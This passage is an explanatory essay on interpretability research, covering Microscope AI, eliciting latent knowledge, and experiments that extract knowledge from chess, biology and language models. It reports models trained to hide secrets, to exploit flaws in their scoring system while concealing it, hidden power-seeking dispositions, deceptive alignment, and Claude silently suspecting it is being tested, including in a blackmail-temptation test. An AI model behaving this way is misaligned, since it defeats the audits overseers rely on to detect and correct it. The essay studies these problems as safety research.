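A network might contain a learned optimiser, a part that searches for ways to reach some goal of its own. This part could act on the world as soon as it had a good opportunity if the network were deployed as an agent, but if the network is used only as a microscope, the optimiser can affect the world only through what researchers read and then do.

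Inspection could easily miss a model's disposition to seize power. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes Hubinger's point that a model may have this disposition without having any plan to act on it, just as a factory's cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Researchers who look for the plan will find nothing. This is a severe problem for anyone who audits an agent before releasing it, but it matters less for Microscope AI, because the model never reaches the situation in which it would form the plan.

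The extracted knowledge can still be dangerous. Researchers might extract a recipe for a new alloy and build bridges with it, then find after twenty years that the metal turns brittle. An optimiser could have shaped the recipe, or the network could have learned a false rule. Laboratory tests would catch many such flaws, but not all of those that take years to appear. The protection also weakens as the recipe gets longer, because people who carry out a thousand steps they do not understand are more or less letting the network act through them.

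The tools can mislead people even when the network contains no optimiser. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. AI Frontiers recounts that when researchers set layers of the model to random values, some of these maps barely changed, so they could not have revealed much about what the model had learned. Olah and his co-authors had warned that the risk grows if developers train a model to look right in an interpretability interface. Such training would also undo the commenter's safety argument, because it would shape the model's internals according to how they affect the people who read them.

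### Trusting a reporter

The owners of the SmartVault have fewer safeguards, because their planner is running and will carry out any plan that passes. They depend on training having produced a direct translator that stays accurate in cases unlike any that people could label. If the reporter is wrong, the owners may not find out until after the diamond is gone, or may never find out.

Christiano and colleagues say that if they were given a powerful AI and had to deal with it immediately, they would train many reporters, with different data and regularisers, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A failed reporter will most likely report what a person would believe, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with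 the others.

Suppose each of ten reporters has a 30% chance of being a direct translator. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is a direct translator is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But all ten learn from human labels and read the same predictor, so they may well fail together. If they always succeed or fail as a group, the probability is still 30%.

Christiano and colleagues thought measures like this might work for ordinary predictors but would almost certainly fail for large models that contain learned optimisers. A hidden optimiser therefore threatens both approaches, but with ELK it is inside a system that is already choosing actions.

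### Worst cases and existing models

Christiano and colleagues think the choice between interpreting a network and training a reporter matters less than the choice of research method. ARC's method is a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a world in which it would fail. An unlikely world is enough to reject the proposal, as long as it is plausible and free of contradictions. Interpretability researchers usually study how existing models store knowledge, then try to extend their methods as models grow.

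ARC considers the worst case mainly because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Researchers can also reject many proposals on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately crude example of how experiments could mislead. A method that fails on an idealised predictor with more than a billion parameters might keep working on a real, messier predictor until that predictor reached a trillion, so experimenters would see good results up to that point.

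ARC's method can reject techniques that would have worked on every model anyone builds. It also might not produce anything usable. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC still had no worst-case solution in 2026. Even a failed search has some value for experimenters, though, because each counterexample describes a specific failure they can look for, such as the human simulator.

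### Critics of both approaches

One argument against both approaches is based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its future faster than by letting it run. For example, ecologists can roughly predict the mix of trees in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. According to this argument, if an advanced AI and its surroundings behave like this, studying the AI's fine-grained internals will not let people predict its actions before it takes them.

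The critique is strongest against attempts to predict an agent's behaviour from its weights. ELK requires less, because the predictor has already done the computation behind its forecast and the reporter only has to translate part of the result. If the predictor can't foresee the theft, it has no latent knowledge of it to elicit. Microscope AI mostly seeks general regularities rather than predictions of particular events.

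Segerie argues that there is probably a better way to do almost anything people want from interpretability. On Microscope AI specifically, he says that economic incentives favour agents and that researchers had learned almost nothing new about the world from networks' internals. He points out that Go players learn from the moves of Go programs, not from their weights. He adds that Microscope AI is not needed for knowledge that is already written down, and that finding new knowledge usually requires experiments, which would make the system an agent.

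Segerie allows for a third possibility, that the knowledge is a deep pattern in existing data, but suspects that a model able to find such patterns without exploring would be dangerously capable. AlphaFold 2's work on protein folding suggests otherwise, since it found patterns in data from experiments people had run, without acting in the world or becoming a general danger. Researchers also used a network to find previously unknown features of cell shape, which is a modest counterexample to his claim about discoveries. His point about incentives is harder to answer, and Olah largely conceded it.

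In a reply to Segerie's post, the researcher Richard Ngo called this the wrong way to reason about novel science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. This is true of nearly every line of research, so it can't settle how much effort this one deserves. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that Segerie has three valid general reasons for doubt, but argues that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability fails to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures.

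Shlegeris and Greenblatt became similarly sceptical through their own research. When they listed problems that interpretability might solve, they often found an easier method that did not require a human-readable explanation. Greenblatt asks whether the field has given up on Olah's dream of decoding whole models. He finds it more promising to train a decoder, a model that translates another model's internals, although he expects this to be very hard. A decoder that answers questions in plain language is close to ELK's reporter, and its users would face the same problem of knowing whether to trust its answers.

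Other researchers aim for less than either proposal does. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

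## What experiments have recovered from models

In 2023, Segerie complained that people had learned almost nothing new from networks' internals. The best reply so far comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. They searched its activations for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

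### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero picks its moves with a network and a search through possible continuations. The search ends up preferring one line of play to others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often lies behind the preference, and that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A direction is a list of weights v, one per activation, and the weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z. For each candidate concept, they looked for the v with the smallest weights that satisfied

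v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t), at every step t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) for those after t moves of a rejected line. Nobody has to name the concept in advance, so the method can in principle find one that no person has. It can also find meaningless directions, because each layer searched has 16,384 activations, enough for many directions to separate two lines of play by chance.

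The filters therefore matter as much as the search. To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the directions that were easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both stages.

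Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 5 of 12, from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterward.

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but higher scores don't show that the grandmasters would win more games. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because that mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. They also had no comparison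 group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves.

Segerie pointed out that Go players learn from programs' moves, not from their weights. The grandmasters also saw only moves. Schut and colleagues used the activations to select which positions belonged together. In one puzzle, White provokes a small pawn move that makes it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later. Schut and colleagues can describe this idea, but they acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The study counts as Microscope AI under the broad definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but it fits less well with Barnes's hope that people would understand everything before they used it.

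Another chess model offers some support for Olah's guess that concepts become less human as models surpass people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

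### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

A medical case comes closer to Hubinger's original sketch, because it produced a rule people can use without the model. Pleiades, made by the company Prima Mente, is a 7-billion-parameter model of human DNA and the chemical marks on it. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how its researchers worked out what the classifier relied on.

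The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. They had not known this in advance and had expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, a kind of chemical mark on DNA that earlier work had linked to Alzheimer's.

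They then built a simple statistical classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, using data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It ranked a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on methylation did so 55% of the time, and one that combined fragment length with methylation and cell-type measurements did so 84% of the time.

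So outside data weakly supported the finding. The data covered only 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for fragment length is wide (0.56 to 0.95) and overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Goodfire acknowledges both problems and says tests on larger groups are under way.

A model can also contain much biological knowledge but lack the kind researchers most want. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. Between 29% and 59% of their features matched entries in databases of known biology, but he found little information about which genes control which. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation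 Models* (2026), he compared the models' internal effects with laboratory experiments that turned genes down. The models got the direction of the change right 56.4% of the time, a little better than chance. They had mostly learned which genes are active together, and better inspection tools would not extract causal knowledge that they never acquired.

### Searching for a direction that means "true"

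In ELK experiments, the researchers usually know the answer already and want to see whether a method can get it out of the model. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this without giving their method any correct answers. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a simple classifier on the activations for both. Training minimised

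loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the two statements being true. The first term makes them add up to one. The second discourages the classifier from giving 0.5 to both. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

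Since no person labels the statements, the classifier cannot learn labellers' mistakes. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a short post on the chess study, notes that both studies extract directions from contrasting pairs. It adds that Burns expected such methods to scale to superhuman systems and to work as an approach to ELK in typical cases, though not necessarily in the worst case.

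But the two statements also differ in properties other than truth. "Alice would agree with this" also holds for only one of them, and a classifier that tracks it can have just as low a loss. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews. The method then tended to find Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This closely resembles the human simulator, even though the method used no human labels.

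*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) describes a more direct test of ARC's problem. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained classifiers on activations from prompts without Bob. On prompts with Bob, the best classifier recovered 89% of the gap between the models' performance without Bob and with him. For example, if a model scored 1.0 without Bob and 0.2 with him, a classifier that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.91 on the Bob prompts.

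When the classifier learned only from easier questions, it recovered 75% of the gap on harder ones. This matters for ELK because the owners in ARC's scenario can label only easy cases. However, the test favored the method. The models had learned to give correct answers in some contexts and wrong ones in others, which may have led them to represent the two separately. The researchers also knew the answers to the hard questions, so they could check that the method had worked.

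*MechELK* (2026) reports further gains from combining sparse autoencoders with experiments that alter activations. It improves on Burns's method by 13.8% at detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and produces 34% fewer false positives than ordinary classifiers. But Burns's method is a weak baseline by 2026, given what Farquhar and colleagues found. *MechELK* also claims to separate genuine knowledge from spurious correlations by testing which signals have a causal effect. Such a test could rule out signals with no effect on the model's output, but not a signal for what people believe, because a model might well use that too.

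### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared methods that read a model's internals with methods that only supply text and read the reply. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

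A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from whatever each method had extracted. Methods that read the model's internals consistently helped the auditor. They included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would output if it stopped there. But the best results in every setting came from methods that need no access to activations. One was to write the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message.

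This result counts against the view that reading internals is the natural way to elicit knowledge, but it partly reflects how Cywiński and colleagues installed the secrets. They trained the models not to reveal them when answering as an assistant, and the tricks get around that training. The tricks might fail on a model that concealed something more thoroughly, and they would be of little use if the model had no words for what it knew.

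### Training a model to read activations

Some researchers now train language models to interpret the activations of other models. Such a model resembles ELK's reporter and does the inspection that Microscope AI requires.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles that take a model's activations and a question as input and answer in plain language. The training data included classification tasks, questions about conversations, and tasks that required predicting the text around an activation. In one demonstration, a model had learned a game in which it gave hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the game and the word. The researchers had chosen the word, so they could check the answer.

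The oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Someone who asked whether a model had noticed a trick would then learn only how the oracle interprets the passage, which is much the same failure as a human simulator's.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to avoid asking questions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first, V, turns one activation vector h into a few paragraphs of text. The second, R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error

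loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This formula contains no human labels, so it doesn't reward V for output that matches what people believe. The human viewpoint may still influence the models through their initial training, because both first train on summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this initial training, the pair accounted for 30–40% of the variation in activations. Further training raised that to 60–80%.

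The formula also doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so V and R could develop a private code. This is a practical version of the objection that a convenient dictionary can make almost any interpretation fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. R rebuilt the activations only slightly less well from the altered text, so most of the information seems to be in its ordinary meaning.

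However, much of V's output is false. For a passage about Korean historical records, it included a source that the passage didn't mention. People can catch such errors by checking the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in V's output for several nearby words. Deleting a true claim also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. These checks all concern claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable way to check V's claims about the model's thinking.

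More training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased in three families of open models, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen reduced the problem by training V to describe a range of activations that would fit the text instead of a single one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the tools could reveal latent knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model and detect a silent fabrication. Performance improved on every test early in training but later declined on some.

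*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar problem with the labels researchers give features. If a label describes something merely correlated with what the feature does, it can predict when the feature is active and then fail when the data change.

The tools have still done well in audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the new tool on a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI auditors with the new tool could discover the motive without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. A tool trained on a later layer revealed individual flaws but not the motive for exploiting them.

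In another case, nobody knew the answer beforehand. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The explanations suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the message indicated this. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The training data confirmed the tool's guess, much as the second group of patients supported the Alzheimer's finding.

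### When nobody can check the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no training data to look up when they studied whether Claude suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They read explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted Claude as suspecting a test if any explanation mentioned one. This happened in 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Claude never voiced suspicion.

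Nobody can observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measurement of that belief moved in the expected direction. It fell or stayed level when they made the test questions more realistic. However, a tool that reconstructed the question and assessed whether it looked like a test would produce the same pattern without detecting Claude's belief. The researchers got better evidence by keeping the questions the same and altering Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measurement rose and fell accordingly. But in a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly voiced suspicion, so it can miss suspicion even when a model states it.

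This is the closest these experiments come to ARC's hard case, but it concerns the model's own state, not a fact about the world such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Mallen and colleagues had answers to their hard questions. No grandmaster could have supplied AlphaZero's answers, but AlphaZero already revealed them in its moves, so a reporter had nothing to elicit.

Interpretability teams have become more practical. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind has turned from complete reverse-engineering to methods it can test on today's models. Anthropic presents plain-language translation as a way to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and they plan to check in future audits whether models suspect they are being tested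 without saying so. They suggest using the tool's explanations to generate hypotheses, then testing these with other methods that may need more resources.
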